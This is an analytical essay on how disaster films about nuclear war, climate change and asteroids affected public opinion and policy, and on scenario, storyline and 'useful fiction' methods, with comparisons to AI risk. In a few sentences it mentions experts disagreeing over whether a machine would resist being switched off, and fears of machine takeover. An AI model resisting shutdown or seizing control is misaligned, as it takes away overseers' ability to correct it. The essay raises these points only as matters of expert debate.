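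## What disaster films did for nuclear war, climate change and asteroids

By surveying people before and after a film comes out, researchers can measure the combined effect of the whole film and the public argument about it, which they can't do in an experiment that shows people a picture of Skynet. They have done this for films about nuclear war and climate change. For asteroids, NASA's budget shows what the government did after two popular films came out in the same year. Experts already took all three dangers seriously when the films appeared. The films' effects on officials are a separate question from their effects on the public, and the evidence for effects on officials is mostly in memos, diaries and budgets.

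### The Day After and its viewers

On 20 November 1983 about 100 million people watched *The Day After*, a television film on the American network ABC in which Soviet missiles hit the Kansas City area and radiation kills many of the survivors. Both sides in the argument over nuclear weapons assumed that the film would change people's minds, and *'Remember! It's Only a Movie!'* (Overpeck, 2012) describes how they prepared for it. Campaigners for a nuclear freeze, which would have stopped the superpowers from adding to their arsenals, got hold of advance copies and organised viewing parties. One boasted that ABC was doing "a $7 million advertising job for our issue". Conservatives who believed that a strong arsenal kept the peace feared an "ignorant public hysteria".

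Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, telephoned random samples of Americans before and after the film on the evening it was broadcast. They found that it didn't transform people's views of nuclear war or armaments. Messages to the White House, Congress, ABC and anti-nuclear groups also showed no sign of a new mass movement. The one surprise was that President Reagan gained support. Crossen and colleagues call this a "rally-round-the-flag" effect, the kind of boost leaders often get in a crisis.

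Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, found much larger changes when they surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. In the second survey, respondents had nuclear war more on their minds, thought they had less chance of surviving one, were less keen to survive it, and had less faith that their own political actions could help prevent it. Yet they were also more likely to say they intended to act against nuclear war, especially if they had watched the film.

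These results are compatible, because Schofield and Pavelchak asked about feelings and intentions, while most polls had asked about government policy. Someone can become more frightened of nuclear war without changing their mind about which policy would best prevent it. Overpeck describes two families followed by a television news programme. The Levys, who supported deterrence, thought the film was propaganda to make Americans disarm. The Bartons, who supported a freeze, thought the film was a slap in the face for the complacent. The families agreed about the film's message, but each came away surer of its existing beliefs.

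Schofield and Pavelchak found many of the same changes among people who hadn't watched the film. They suggest that the publicity had its own effect, which is plausible because newspapers and television had discussed the film for weeks. But that makes the film's contribution harder to isolate. Viewers and non-viewers were also exposed to other news, including the Soviet walkout from missile talks in Geneva three days after the broadcast. The intentions may not have led to much, given that Crossen and colleagues found no new movement.

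The expected hysteria didn't happen. Some psychiatrists had advised people not to watch the film alone, and counsellors staffed telephone hotlines, but few people called. Overpeck quotes a student who had been an extra in the film and planned to "curl up with my teddy bear and watch the end of the world".

### The White House prepares

Reagan's staff took *The Day After* seriously. Kevin Hopkins, who directed the White House Office of Policy Information, saw it in early November and wrote to Edwin Meese, one of the president's senior advisers. In the memo, which survives in a folder labelled with the film's title, Hopkins (1983) warned that the film could significantly affect public opinion. He proposed that Reagan speak on television for five minutes just before it began, and drafted both the speech and a newspaper article advising supporters of a strong defence how to respond.

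In the article, Hopkins advised supporters not to mock the film's weak dialogue, attack ABC for showing it, complain about its political bias, deny that nuclear war could happen, or argue about exactly how bad it would be. He thought such complaints would look like quibbling and make supporters less credible. Instead, they should accept that the horror was real and shift the argument to how to prevent it.

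Hopkins then rewrote the plot so that a nuclear freeze was to blame for the war. In his version, Reagan declares the freeze, the Soviets feel emboldened and close off West Berlin, as they do in the film, and the war follows as before. "The script could have been written just as credibly this way", he remarks, "Or any number of ways." Yudkowsky made the same objection to fictional evidence 24 years later. The objection is fair, though it applies equally to Hopkins's version. Scientists could check the film's picture of what a bomb does to a city, but the writer chose the events that led to the war.

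Secretary of State George Shultz spoke on ABC straight after the film. He called it a vivid portrayal of the fact that nuclear war is "simply not acceptable", and said this had been the basis of American policy for decades. Viewers who had just watched Kansas City burn therefore heard the government agree with them, which may be one reason Reagan gained support.

### Did the film change Reagan's policy?

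Admirers of the film often make a bigger claim, that it turned Reagan towards arms control. He watched it at Camp David and wrote in his *Diary Entry* (1983) for 10 October that it was "very effective & left me greatly depressed". But he concluded in the same entry that the country must make every effort to maintain a deterrent and prevent such a war, which was already his policy. In his *Diary Entry* (1983) for 18 November, two days before the broadcast, he called the film "anti-nuke" propaganda and described a plan to "take it over" and present it as a reason to continue existing policy.

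The November entry also records other influences on Reagan. That day he had "a most sobering experience" in the White House situation room, where the defence secretary and the country's top general briefed him on the complete plan for responding to a nuclear attack. He felt the Soviets were so "paranoid about being attacked" that somebody ought to reassure them, and he and Shultz had talked about opening new channels to them. Earlier that month, according to Overpeck, the Soviet military had nearly mistaken a NATO exercise for a first strike. Anyone who credits the film with a later change in Reagan has to separate its effect from these other influences.

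Overpeck concludes that *The Day After* had "no immediately noticeable impact on Reagan's foreign policy". Reagan continued to insist on deploying new American missiles in Europe. In Overpeck's account of Reagan's memoirs, the film helped convince him that nobody could win a nuclear war, and he ordered faster research on missile defence, a programme he had announced eight months before the broadcast.

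In 1987 Reagan signed a treaty with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev that abolished a whole class of missiles, including the ones he had sent to Europe. But this aim was older than the film. According to the speech Hopkins drafted in 1983, the United States had already proposed removing such missiles from Europe altogether, and the Soviets had refused. The film may still have made Reagan readier to compromise, and his depression is some evidence that it moved him. But a diary entry about deterrence is not enough to show that the film produced a treaty four years later.

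### A House of Dynamite

Kathryn Bigelow's *A House of Dynamite* (2025), released 42 years later, also centres on missile defence. Somebody launches a single nuclear missile at Chicago, and both interceptors the military fires at it fail. The fictional defence secretary is furious that a $50 billion system is no more reliable than a coin toss.

The Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency disputed this in an internal memo dated 16 October 2025. The memo was meant to keep the agency's leaders from being "surprised" if the film came up in meetings, according to a Bloomberg report carried by The Japan Times (2025). NewsNation's *Pentagon slams Netflix's 'A House of Dynamite' over defense missile portrayal* reports that the agency said the coin-toss figure came from earlier prototypes and that its current interceptors had a 100% record in more than a decade of tests.

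Both figures have some basis, as the physicist Laura Grego explains in *A House of Dynamite Gets It Right* (Grego, 2025). The system has had 20 intercept tests in 25 years and failed about half of them. Only three took place in the last decade. All three succeeded, which makes a 100% record, but a system that hits half the time would hit three in a row one time in eight. No test has included the decoys and other tricks that a capable enemy would use, so neither figure gives the chance of stopping a real attack.

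The missile in the film arrives alone and undisguised, which makes it an easier test of the defense system than a real attack would be. Edward Markey, a Democratic senator, put the system's success rate in tests at 55% in a letter (Senator Markey's office, 2025). If each interceptor independently has that chance of success, two will both miss about one time in five, so the film's central event would be unlucky but not extraordinary.

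As in 1983, people drew the lesson they already favoured. Grego wants the United States and Russia to negotiate limits on their weapons. In RAND's *'House of Dynamite' and Where U.S. Missile Defense Goes from Here* (2025), the security specialists William Courtney and Peter Wilson hope the film will revive interest in better missile defence. According to the journalist Nicholas Slayton, the Pentagon also made the case for missile defence in its memo, arguing that the film "highlights that deterrence can fail" and so reinforces the need for an active defence.

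The dispute brought an obscure test record into the news, where readers could compare the two figures. Markey also asked the Pentagon for the full results. The memo partly went against Hopkins's old advice, since disputing the film's accuracy gave everyone a reason to look up the numbers. There is less evidence that the film changed spending. Grego notes that Congress had already given $25 billion to President Trump's Golden Dome, a much larger missile defence project.

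### The Day After Tomorrow

*The Day After* was reasonably faithful to what scientists knew about nuclear explosions, but Roland Emmerich's *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004) was much less faithful to climate science. In the film, global warming shuts down the ocean circulation that carries warm water into the North Atlantic. A wave drowns Manhattan, storms freeze people where they stand, and a new ice age begins almost at once. Environmental campaigners hoped the film would win support for their cause, while many climate scientists feared it would make the subject look silly.

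Three teams surveyed audiences. Anthony Leiserowitz's *Before and After The Day After Tomorrow* (2004) used two representative surveys of Americans, one a week before the film's release and one four weeks later, and added interviews with people who had seen it. Leiserowitz found that the film had a considerable effect on how those viewers saw the risks of global warming. Comparing them with people who hadn't seen it is useful, but the viewers had chosen to see a film about climate change, so the two groups may already have differed.

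The other teams surveyed the same people as they entered and left the cinema. Lowe, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *Does tomorrow ever come?*, collected complete answers from 301 filmgoers in Norwich, England. Only 5% said they had come because climate or environmental films interested them. Reusswig, Schwarzkopf and Pohlenz (2004), in *Double Impact*, matched the answers of 1,118 people in six German cities, where 36% said an interest in climate was one of their reasons for coming.

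| | Before the film | After the film |
|---|---|---|
| Norwich: concern about climate change (1 to 5) | 4.20 | 4.39 |
| Norwich: likelihood of experiencing it in one's lifetime (1 to 8) | 5.55 | 5.32 |
| Germany: climate change is "very probable" | 41.8% | 25.7% |
| Germany: "rather probable" | 49.2% | 62.9% |
| Germany: "rather" or "very" improbable | 9.0% | 11.4% |

In both countries, people left the cinema less sure that climate change would happen. But in Norwich they were more concerned about it, and in Germany they were more willing to act or to demand political action. The changes in Norwich were small. About 61% of filmgoers reported the same concern as before, 26% reported more and 12% reported less. In Germany, few people stopped believing in climate change. Of the 461 who had called it very probable, half moved one step down to "rather probable" and only 17 moved to either of the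 "improbable" answers.

Neither team used a control group. People who answer the same questions twice in one evening may change their answers for reasons unrelated to the film, and some may claim good intentions because they think they should. Still, both teams, working separately in different countries, found that belief and concern moved in opposite directions, so the result is less likely to be a coincidence.

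### How wrong physics can lower belief and raise concern

Reusswig and colleagues had expected the film to make climate change seem more probable. Research on availability would suggest this too, since a frozen New York is easy to call to mind. They think viewers gave a lower probability afterwards because the film changed what they understood by "climate change". Before the film, people had pictured slow warming, melting ice caps and more floods. They then watched storms in which the temperature fell by 150 degrees Fahrenheit, which couldn't happen. If a viewer took the second questionnaire to be asking about events like those, a lower probability was a sensible answer.

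Reusswig and colleagues admit this is speculative, but it fits what viewers said they had learned. When asked for an example, 19% of answers were about ocean circulation and 15% were about cold or an ice age. Hardly any of that would have been in the picture of slow, steady change that viewers had before seeing the film.

Concern can rise at the same time because it depends on how bad an outcome would be as well as how likely it is. Suppose a viewer thinks climate change is 90% likely and rates its harm at 10, so the expected harm is 9. If the film persuades her that climate change is only 70% likely but that its harm would be 20, the expected harm rises to 14 even though she is less convinced it will happen.

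The Norwich researchers found another problem when they held discussions with 11 of the filmgoers a month later. One complained that "you didn't know exactly where the truth ended and Hollywood started", and thought the film would have had more impact if he had known. Another found the whole film unbelievable because the world can't freeze in a day. Scientists took a shutdown of the Atlantic circulation seriously, though they disagreed about how likely it was. A viewer who can't separate that possibility from the instant ice age may reject both.

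The forecasters in Istanbul did the opposite, raising their estimate of a diplomatic break when they were given a believable cause, an invasion of Poland. A detail that people find impossible can apparently lower their estimate of the broader event. Both are mistakes if the question is about the broader event, since an implausible story about one way it could happen doesn't make the other ways less likely. A film in which a computer becomes conscious and hates humanity could therefore make people more afraid of AI and also more doubtful that it will cause a disaster, though nobody has tested this with an AI film.

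The bad physics in *The Day After Tomorrow* didn't seem to hurt scientists' reputation. The film's hero is a climate researcher whose warnings the vice president ignores, and Reusswig and colleagues conclude that the film improved viewers' opinion of science and of scientists' role in politics.

The effects probably didn't last long or spread far. A Norwich participant said "the feelings fade" as you get on with your daily life, and the participants who had acted on their concern had mostly recycled more. Others said the film hadn't told them what to do. A cinema release also reaches fewer people than a television event like *The Day After*. If one adult in ten sees a film and each becomes 0.2 points more concerned, the national average rises by only 0.02 points.

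None of the three teams looked at whether *The Day After Tomorrow* affected officials. The film ends with the vice president, who has become president, apologising to the world on television, but the real American government stayed out of the Kyoto Protocol, the greenhouse gas treaty it had already rejected.

### Deep Impact, Armageddon and the 1998 hearing

Asteroids seem to offer a better example of films that prompted a government to act. *Deep Impact*, about a comet heading for Earth, opened in May 1998, and *Armageddon*, about an asteroid the size of Texas, followed in July. In Breaking Defense's *Preventing Asteroid Armageddon*, a specialist who later testified to the Senate on the subject recounts that Congress then held hearings, NASA's budget for finding dangerous objects rose from $1.5 million to $3 million, and NASA opened an office for the work.

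The dates don't support the idea that the films started this. The astronomer Clark Chapman, who took part in many of the events, wrote an account of them in October 1998, *History of the Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard* (Chapman, 1998). The table combines his account with NASA's records of the hearings.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 1990 | A House committee directs NASA to study how to find and deflect asteroids |
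| 1992 | A NASA committee proposes six telescopes and a 25-year search |
| March 1993 | The House holds a hearing |
| July 1994 | A comet, Shoemaker-Levy 9, hits Jupiter, and Congress asks NASA for a search plan |
| August 1995 | NASA sends Congress a 10-year plan costing about $60 million, but advises against starting it |
| 11 March 1998 | Astronomers announce that a mile-wide asteroid could hit Earth in 2028, then correct the error the next day |
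| May 1998 | *Deep Impact* opens |
| 21 May 1998 | The House holds another hearing |
| July 1998 | *Armageddon* opens, and NASA announces its new office |

The comet collision with Jupiter did more than any argument to make the danger of an impact believable. It left black marks as large as the Earth, which amateurs could see through garden telescopes. Even so, budget pressure led NASA to turn down the plan that followed. Chapman writes that the false alarm of March 1998 revived Congress's interest and led to the hearing in May.

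*Asteroids* (1998), NASA's own summary of that hearing, reports that the agency's witness, Carl Pilcher, told members it had already doubled the search budget to $3 million. Members complained that this was still too little compared with the 1995 plan. One objected that NASA could find $50 million for the vice president's project to beam pictures of Earth into people's homes. *Deep Impact* had been in cinemas for less than three weeks, and *Armageddon* had not yet been released.

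The films may still have helped publicise the hearing, though that is a much smaller achievement than causing it. Studios had been promoting them, so NASA and Congress knew that reporters would soon be asking about asteroids. On the day of the hearing, The Christian Science Monitor's *If Asteroids Drop In, Will We See Them Coming?* began with the crowds at *Deep Impact*. The timing would have suited a subcommittee that wanted to embarrass NASA.

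It isn't certain how quickly the money arrived. The Christian Science Monitor reported that NASA was spending $3 million that year, about $1 million less than experts had recommended in 1995. Chapman, writing in October, knew of no concrete increase.

The films probably did more for public awareness. A poll in early 1993 found that only a quarter of Americans had heard of the danger. After the summer of 1998, Chapman thought that few people were still unaware of it, but he had no new poll to confirm this, and the comet, the false alarm and a run of television documentaries had also raised awareness. Both films did well at the box office. Chapman found *Armageddon* preposterous in almost every respect, but *Deep Impact* had scientific advisers and made comparatively few errors.

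Ridicule was already an obstacle before either film came out. Chapman describes a "giggle factor" that went with any talk of asteroids, and columnists made fun of Vice President Dan Quayle for expressing concern about them in a speech. This is a precedent for Piper's fear that AI risk would sound ridiculous. The films might have made the ridicule worse or made the subject familiar enough to discuss, but we can't tell which from Chapman's history.

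### Following the money

If the films had created lasting political support, NASA's spending should have grown afterwards. Casey Dreier of the Planetary Society, which campaigns for space exploration, traced that spending in *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%* (Dreier, 2019). The first row comes from the 1998 hearing.

| Financial year | Spending on asteroid search and defence |
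|---|---|
| 1998 | $3 million |
| 2008 | $3.3 million |
| 2010 | $5.8 million |
| 2012 | $20.4 million |
| 2014 | $40.5 million |
| 2017 | $60 million |
| 2019 | $157 million |

Ten years after the films, spending was only 10% higher, a cut after inflation. Politicians still remembered the films, though. At a hearing in 2002, Representative Anthony Weiner argued that a country able to put $100 million into "a summer flick" could afford to give NASA the means to make people safer, as TerraDaily reported. In 2005 Congress ordered NASA to find 90% of nearby objects at least 140 metres across by 2020, but provided no money for it. Two years later, a NASA official told Congress that the agency couldn't do more with what it had, according to AFP's *NASA pressed to avert catastrophic Deep Impact* (2007).

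Dreier attributes the later budget growth to NASA's other plans. In 2010 the Obama administration cancelled a programme to return astronauts to the Moon and chose an asteroid as the new destination. NASA then had to find asteroids worth visiting, so it asked for five times as much money to look for them. The budget doubled again in 2014, when NASA planned to drag a small asteroid into orbit around the Moon. The next big increase paid for DART, a spacecraft built to test whether a collision could deflect an asteroid. Dreier suspects Congress liked DART partly because a laboratory in Maryland was running out of planetary missions to build.

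Even a real explosion had less effect on NASA's asteroid budget than you might expect. In February 2013 a meteor blew up over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured about 1,200 people, mostly with flying glass. The budget doubled the following year, but Dreier points out that the White House had settled on that increase before the meteor arrived. Someone who looked only at the order of events would have credited Chelyabinsk, just as people credit the films for the 1998 increase.

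A later set of slides, The Planetary Society's *How Planetary Defense Grew More Than 4000% in 15 Years*, summarizes the conclusion as "External events drive policy" and "Internal events drive funding". Its list of external events runs from a close approach in 1989 to Chelyabinsk and includes no films. The Society wasn't testing films, so the omission proves little by itself. Dreier's evidence also shows more about how NASA justified its requests than about what persuaded each politician. A film could have made legislators slightly more receptive for years without leaving a trace in any budget. But any such effect was too weak to produce funding until NASA became interested in asteroids for other reasons.

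### What AI has in common with these dangers

When the films came out, institutions already existed that could respond to all three dangers. For nuclear war, in 1983, there were arms negotiators, an organised freeze movement and a government with a policy to defend. Climate change had a treaty. The asteroid searchers had telescopes and a costed plan, so members of Congress who wanted to act could tell NASA exactly what to fund. AI has researchers who study how to keep systems under control, companies that employ them, and legislatures that hold hearings, but it doesn't have a treaty for voters to defend or a costed plan that most experts endorse.

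Scientists also agreed about the basics. They knew what a nuclear weapon does to a city, that greenhouse gases warm the planet, and that large objects have struck the Earth and will do so again. They could therefore tell the public which parts of a film were wrong without casting doubt on the danger itself. Correcting a film about AI is harder. An expert can say that time travel is nonsense, but Russell and LeCun would disagree about whether a machine would resist being switched off. Most of the experts in Field's survey thought the risk deserved technical researchers' concern, but experts can agree on that and still disagree about what a machine would do.

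Third, people can measure something relevant to each of these dangers. Governments count warheads, and climate scientists measure carbon dioxide. In 1998 astronomers thought there were 2,000 to 3,000 near-Earth objects more than a kilometre wide, and they had found about 7% of them. NASA could therefore aim to find 90%, and Congress could check its progress. These measurements had limits, because nobody could calculate the chance of a nuclear war from the number of warheads.

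People can count AI incidents too, as the Centre for Long-Term Resilience did, but there is no fixed total to count toward. Each asteroid discovery brings the search closer to completion because the number of asteroids is roughly known and doesn't grow. A rise in AI incidents might mean that systems are becoming more dangerous, that more people are using them, or that people are getting better at counting incidents. A legislator who wanted a target like NASA's 90% would first have to define the total that the percentage referred to.

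If AI follows the pattern of asteroids, incidents like the break-in at Hugging Face are more likely than films to lead to hearings and new rules, and money will come most easily for work that also serves another purpose. A film could still spread the idea and make people more anxious, but it would have less influence over which policy they support, and the range of policies is unusually wide. People who fear a machine takeover already disagree about whether to stop building powerful systems, slow down by treaty, or hurry to build a safe one first. After a frightening film about AI, a company in the last group could do what Reagan planned to do with *The Day After* and tell viewers that the film shows why the company must continue its work.

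## How other fields write about futures that have not happened

Scientists, company planners and officials also have to describe events that nobody has seen, and some have found ways to do it without claiming to know what will happen. But in nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules, a frightening story became better known than the proposal it came from, and the researchers who won public funding cut themselves off from the man who had told it.

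### Grey goo and the chemists

According to *Nanotechnology* (Baum, 2003), K. Eric Drexler's book *Engines of Creation* (1986) described a world transformed by molecular assemblers, devices that would build things by positioning molecules with atomic precision. Drexler thought they could make almost anything without pollution. He also warned that self-copying assemblers and thinking machines threatened life on Earth.

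Drexler illustrated the danger of self-replicating machines with one that copies itself every 1,000 seconds. After ten hours and 36 doublings, there would be 2^36 machines, or about 69 billion. In under two days they would outweigh the Earth, though Drexler added that they would run out of raw material long before. People came to call an escape of such machines "grey goo". The arithmetic is correct, but it is doubtful whether anyone could build a machine that copies itself in the open using only what it finds there.

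In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy spread the warning in a *Wired* essay, which Field later gave to some of his AI experts. In Michael Crichton's 2002 novel *Prey*, a company in the Nevada desert loses control of a swarm of tiny machines that reproduce, learn and hunt people. Crichton added the hunting for the thriller, whereas Drexler's machines were dangerous because, like mould, they would use up whatever they grew on.

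Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, thought assemblers were impossible. In 2001 he argued that an assembler would need many tiny "fingers" to control all the atoms in a reaction. Fingers made of atoms, he said, would be too fat to fit and would stick to whatever they picked up. Drexler answered in an open letter that his assemblers had no fingers and, like enzymes, would bring whole molecules together and let them react.

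Smalley objected to the comparison with enzymes, asking how a machine that relied on them could make steel or silicon when enzymes need water. Drexler had meant only that enzymes position molecules without fingers, and he replied that his factories would use conveyors and computer-controlled arms, with no enzymes at all. Smalley answered that pushing two molecules together usually produces the wrong reaction, so a machine could reliably make very few products this way. Smalley also told Drexler that he was living in a "pretend world", but only after giving chemical reasons that a chemist could test.

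He ended by saying that he had recently spoken to about 700 school pupils near Houston and read the 30 best of their essays on nanotechnology. Nearly half assumed that self-replicating nanobots were possible, and most were deeply worried. "You and people around you have scared our children," he wrote. He didn't say where the pupils had got the idea.

Funded research followed Smalley's position. KurzweilAI's *Drexler vs. Smalley on molecular assembly* (2003), which was sympathetic to Drexler, described American policy as excluding molecular assembly. The New Atlantis (2004) reported that an industry spokesman dismissed Drexler's "fantasies", but argued that legislators believed they were paying for Drexler's vision rather than for products like stain-resistant trousers. So the speculation had attracted money as well as fear. Even Smalley told Drexler that reading *Engines of Creation* had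 led him to work in the field.

It is unclear how much of the separation was due to fiction. Smalley published his objections a year before *Prey* came out, so the novel can't have prompted them. The chemistry was also unsettled. In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict what assemblers could make, how fast, or with how many errors. That was a reason to leave them out of a research budget, but hardly a reason to denounce them. Baum reports that Smalley feared the field would lose public support if people talked about its dangers, which probably explains the tone. In *Bounding an emerging technology*, Kaplan and Radin (2011) treat the exchange as partly a fight over whose research counted as nanotechnology, which affected funding and legislation.

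*Revolutionary and Familiar, Inevitable and Precarious* (Sparrow, 2007) notes that enthusiasts described nanotechnology as both revolutionary and familiar. Calling it revolutionary attracts investment, and calling it familiar reassures people who ask about the risks.

Drexler's story also stayed in circulation after his proposal had changed. By 2003 he was describing factories with "no swarms of roaming, replicating nanobots", but Smalley still ended by attacking the self-replicating nanobot of Drexler's dreams. Drexler later said he wished he had never used the term "grey goo". Yudkowsky has had the same trouble with his paperclips. A chemist who worked on fabrics could truthfully say that she wasn't trying to build a replicator, but AI researchers can't distance themselves from the story in the same way, because the largest AI companies openly plan to build superintelligence.

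### Several futures at once

In the 1950s Herman Kahn worked on nuclear strategy at the RAND Corporation, where he faced the problem Wiener had described, that nobody had fought a war in which both sides used nuclear weapons. Kahn and his colleagues wrote scenarios, a word they took from film-making, which set out step by step how a crisis might begin and what each side might do next. Shepherd, Boyd and colleagues (2018) note in *Storylines* that a scenario in this tradition has to be plausible and self-consistent, but is not a prediction.

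Pierre Wack and other planners at the oil company Shell took up the method around 1970. They separated what was already bound to happen from what was still open. Wack's example of the first was a flood that will reach cities down the Ganges within days of heavy rain upstream. In the oil market, demand was growing fast, and some exporting countries already earned more than they could usefully spend, so they had little reason to keep pumping more. Nobody knew when or how those countries would act. Shell's planners therefore wrote several futures, including one with a sharp rise in the price, and showed them to managers before the Arab oil embargo of October 1973, when the price roughly quadrupled within months.

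This method lets readers identify what the planners treat as settled, because it stays the same in every scenario while the questions they regard as open are answered differently. *AI 2027* has two endings, but they share the same story until the committee votes, so comparing them reveals little about the assumptions behind the earlier events.

Wack later wrote that Shell had reacted faster than its rivals. His account is the most famous evidence for scenario planning, but it covers one company in one crisis and comes from the man who ran the exercise. The evidence on forecasts is less encouraging. When the psychologist Philip Tetlock had experts work through scenarios for the future of Canada, they raised the probabilities of so many outcomes that the total came to well over 100%. As in Istanbul, detail made each future seem more likely, and considering several futures didn't prevent this.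 A forecaster can correct the total by scaling the probabilities down. If three rival outcomes are given 60%, 50% and 40%, they add up to 150%, and dividing each figure by 1.5 reduces them to 40%, 33% and 27%.

### Climate storylines

Climate scientists usually describe uncertainty by running many models and reporting how often a result appears. Shepherd and colleagues explain that this can mislead because the models share some errors, so their agreement isn't independent evidence. Where the models disagree, for instance about the paths of storms, averaging them can blur their differences and give a result that no single model produced.

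The scientists' alternative is the storyline, a "physically self-consistent unfolding" of past events or of plausible future ones. They ask what would follow if certain things happened, and how plausible those things are. They assign no probability in advance to the storyline or its first event, so they avoid the confusion that Tversky and Kahneman suspected among the forecasters in Istanbul.

Shepherd and colleagues start from a flood in the Swiss Alps. A cold front brought heavy snow from 8 October 2011. On 10 October a warm front brought a long band of very moist air, and rain fell on the fresh snow. Rain and meltwater sent floods and mud into two valleys, blocking roads and a tunnel. Weather models had failed to predict the flood because a small local air current concentrated the rain on one side of a valley, which got more than three times as much as the other.

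Scientists can build a storyline about the future by keeping the same winds and warming the air. Air can hold about 7% more water vapour for each extra degree Celsius, so air 3 degrees warmer could hold about 23% more (1.07^3 ≈ 1.23). That calculation rests on well-tested physics, but the return of the same winds is an assumption. The season matters too, because warming should make rain on snow less common in autumn and more common in winter. Frozen winter ground would worsen flooding by absorbing less of the water, but colder snow would lessen it by taking more energy to melt.

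The same division works for climate change in general. Scientists are confident about how warming affects heat and moisture, and much less confident about how it affects winds. They can hold the effects on heat and moisture fixed and write a separate storyline for each plausible change in winds. They invent little, since the events have to be physically possible.

The evidence that storylines change decisions comes from individual cases, and the New York case is mixed. Studies from 1995 onwards described what a hurricane would do to the city's transport, and some simulated the flood from a particular imagined storm. Yet in 2009 the city opened a new subway station at South Ferry, which cost about $550 million, without substantial flood protection. Hurricane Sandy flooded it three years later, and it didn't reopen until 2017. But the transit authority had learned from the warnings which tunnels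 would flood, and it took the cheap precaution of removing the electrical signal equipment before the storm. Shepherd and colleagues think this may have got most of the subway running within a week instead of a month.

British water companies used an account of how intense storms might change to write design guidance for drains. In the Netherlands, a storyline of extreme sea level rise led officials to commission a study of what such a rise would mean for the country's defences. Shepherd and colleagues chose these cases to support their method, and none includes a comparison with a similar city or country that did not use storylines. The approach has still spread, and *Varieties of approaches to constructing Physical Climate Storylines* (Baldissera Pacchetti, Coulter and colleagues, 2024) reviews the different ways of building a storyline.

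Shepherd and colleagues deliberately rely on the availability heuristic, hoping that a vivid account of a disaster will make up for readers having no memory of one. The account could also make readers worry too much, and because a storyline has no probability attached, they can't tell from it how much worry is warranted.

### A thriller with endnotes

In P. W. Singer and August Cole's novel *Ghost Fleet* (2015), China's new rulers disable American satellites, attack Pearl Harbor and occupy Hawaii. Singer told The Diplomat (2015) that more than 20 pages of endnotes document every technology and trend in the story. The authors call this "useful fiction" or FICINT, short for fictional intelligence. Cole and Singer, in *Thinking The Unthinkable With Useful Fiction*, whose title echoes one of Kahn's, set out the rules:

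- Any technology in the story must already exist or be in development.
- The story takes place in the real world, no more than a generation or two ahead.
- Characters act as real people would, and plans go wrong.
- Writers do the research that nonfiction would need, and show their sources.

The endnotes separate fact from invention better than any film does, but they mostly cover equipment. A note can prove that somebody is building an anti-satellite weapon, but not that China would use it or that the attack would work. The novel's plot depends more on the expectation of rivalry with China than on any gadget. Singer and Cole told War on the Rocks in 2025 that they had based that expectation on China's history, its military doctrine, the Communist Party's messages and "our gut instincts".

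Cole and Singer also compare their method to parents blending spinach into a fruit smoothie. The comparison is odd because the method's value depends on readers knowing which parts are real. A reader may remember the battle but forget whether it had a note. Fictional stories can mix with factual knowledge and crowd it out, according to research described in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *How Tom Clancy Novels Shaped American Foreign Policy* (2018).

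In one story Cole and Singer tell, an admiral at a meeting of the Joint Chiefs of Staff said that *Ghost Fleet* had kept him up. One of the book's scenarios involved a weakness in one of his programmes, and an endnote showed that the weakness was real. The person sitting next to him promised to look into it, which eventually led to an investigation to fix it. If the story is accurate, the book changed a decision by pointing to a fact that officials could check.

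Cole and Singer's other evidence is weaker. They report briefing more than 75 military and government organisations, and mention a $3.6 billion programme of unmanned ships that the Navy named "Ghost Fleet". But the Navy might have built the ships anyway, and the name is also old slang for mothballed warships. New Lines Magazine's *The Imagined Intelligence Seducing the Military* reports such effects as Cole and Singer's own claims. They also cite Daniel and Musgrave's *Synthetic Experiences* (2017) for the finding that stories can influence policymakers as much as academic sources do. Daniel and Musgrave propose a theory of how that could happen, and the passage Cole and Singer quote says only that the novel "may be more effective" than ordinary arguments at converting readers.

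The lack of firm evidence hasn't reduced demand for such fiction. Defense One (2026) launched a column called "Fictional Intelligence" in February, and Singer's *Useful Fiction* lists a piece for US Special Operations Command dated June 2026. Readers can also now compare several novels about the same possible war, as Shell's managers compared scenarios. Jacobsen, in *The Uses and Limits of Speculative Fiction*, considers *Ghost Fleet* alongside two later novels about a war between the United States and China.

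### "This is only an exercise"

American officials have rehearsed for asteroid strikes since 2013. In April 2024, about 95 people spent two days on a scenario in which an invented asteroid had a 72% chance of hitting the Earth in 14 years. Its size was uncertain, and astronomers wouldn't be able to observe it again for seven months. NASA's *Planetary Defense Interagency Tabletop Exercise 5 After-Action Report* labels its maps and charts "EXERCISE ONLY".

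For a conference in 2025, organisers invented another asteroid, 2024 PDC25. NASA's Center for Near-Earth Object Studies, or CNEOS, explains that the three letters in the name are a safeguard, because astronomers would never give a real asteroid such a name. Participants first learned of a 1 in 10,000 chance of impact in 2041. Within two months of the imaginary discovery it had risen to 1.6%. A later notice, IAWN's *Updated potential for impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 PDC25*, bears the date April 2028. It puts the chance at 100% and the danger zone in Angola and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. (IAWN is the International Asteroid Warning Network.)

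Changing odds are the hardest part to explain to the public. Suppose astronomers know only that an asteroid will cross a line 100 Earth-widths long, and that the Earth is somewhere on the line. If every crossing point is equally likely, the chance of a hit is 1%. Better observations shorten the line to 25 Earth-widths. If the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 4%, though the asteroid hasn't changed course. The next observations will probably leave the Earth off the line, and the chance will fall to zero.

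On 27 December 2024, eleven days after organisers released the second stage of that exercise, a telescope in Chile found a real asteroid, 2024 YR4, that followed this pattern. Its chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 rose to 3.1% on 18 February 2025, then fell below 1% within two days. In *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4*, Borzych (2025) reports that journalists often asked why the number kept changing, and that consistent answers helped them understand. The warning network notified the United Nations for the first time. Borzych credits decades of work on telescopes and international coordination for the response. The rehearsals may have helped too, but one case can't show how officials would have managed without them.

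NASA records what happens after each exercise, which most scenario writers don't do. The 2022 exercise identified 11 gaps. By 2024 NASA had trained more people to run its damage models and held three workshops on sending a spacecraft quickly to inspect an asteroid. It still lacked adequate radar and hadn't refined its strategy against misinformation. Some of the listed progress would have happened anyway, since it includes a space telescope that NASA had been planning for years.

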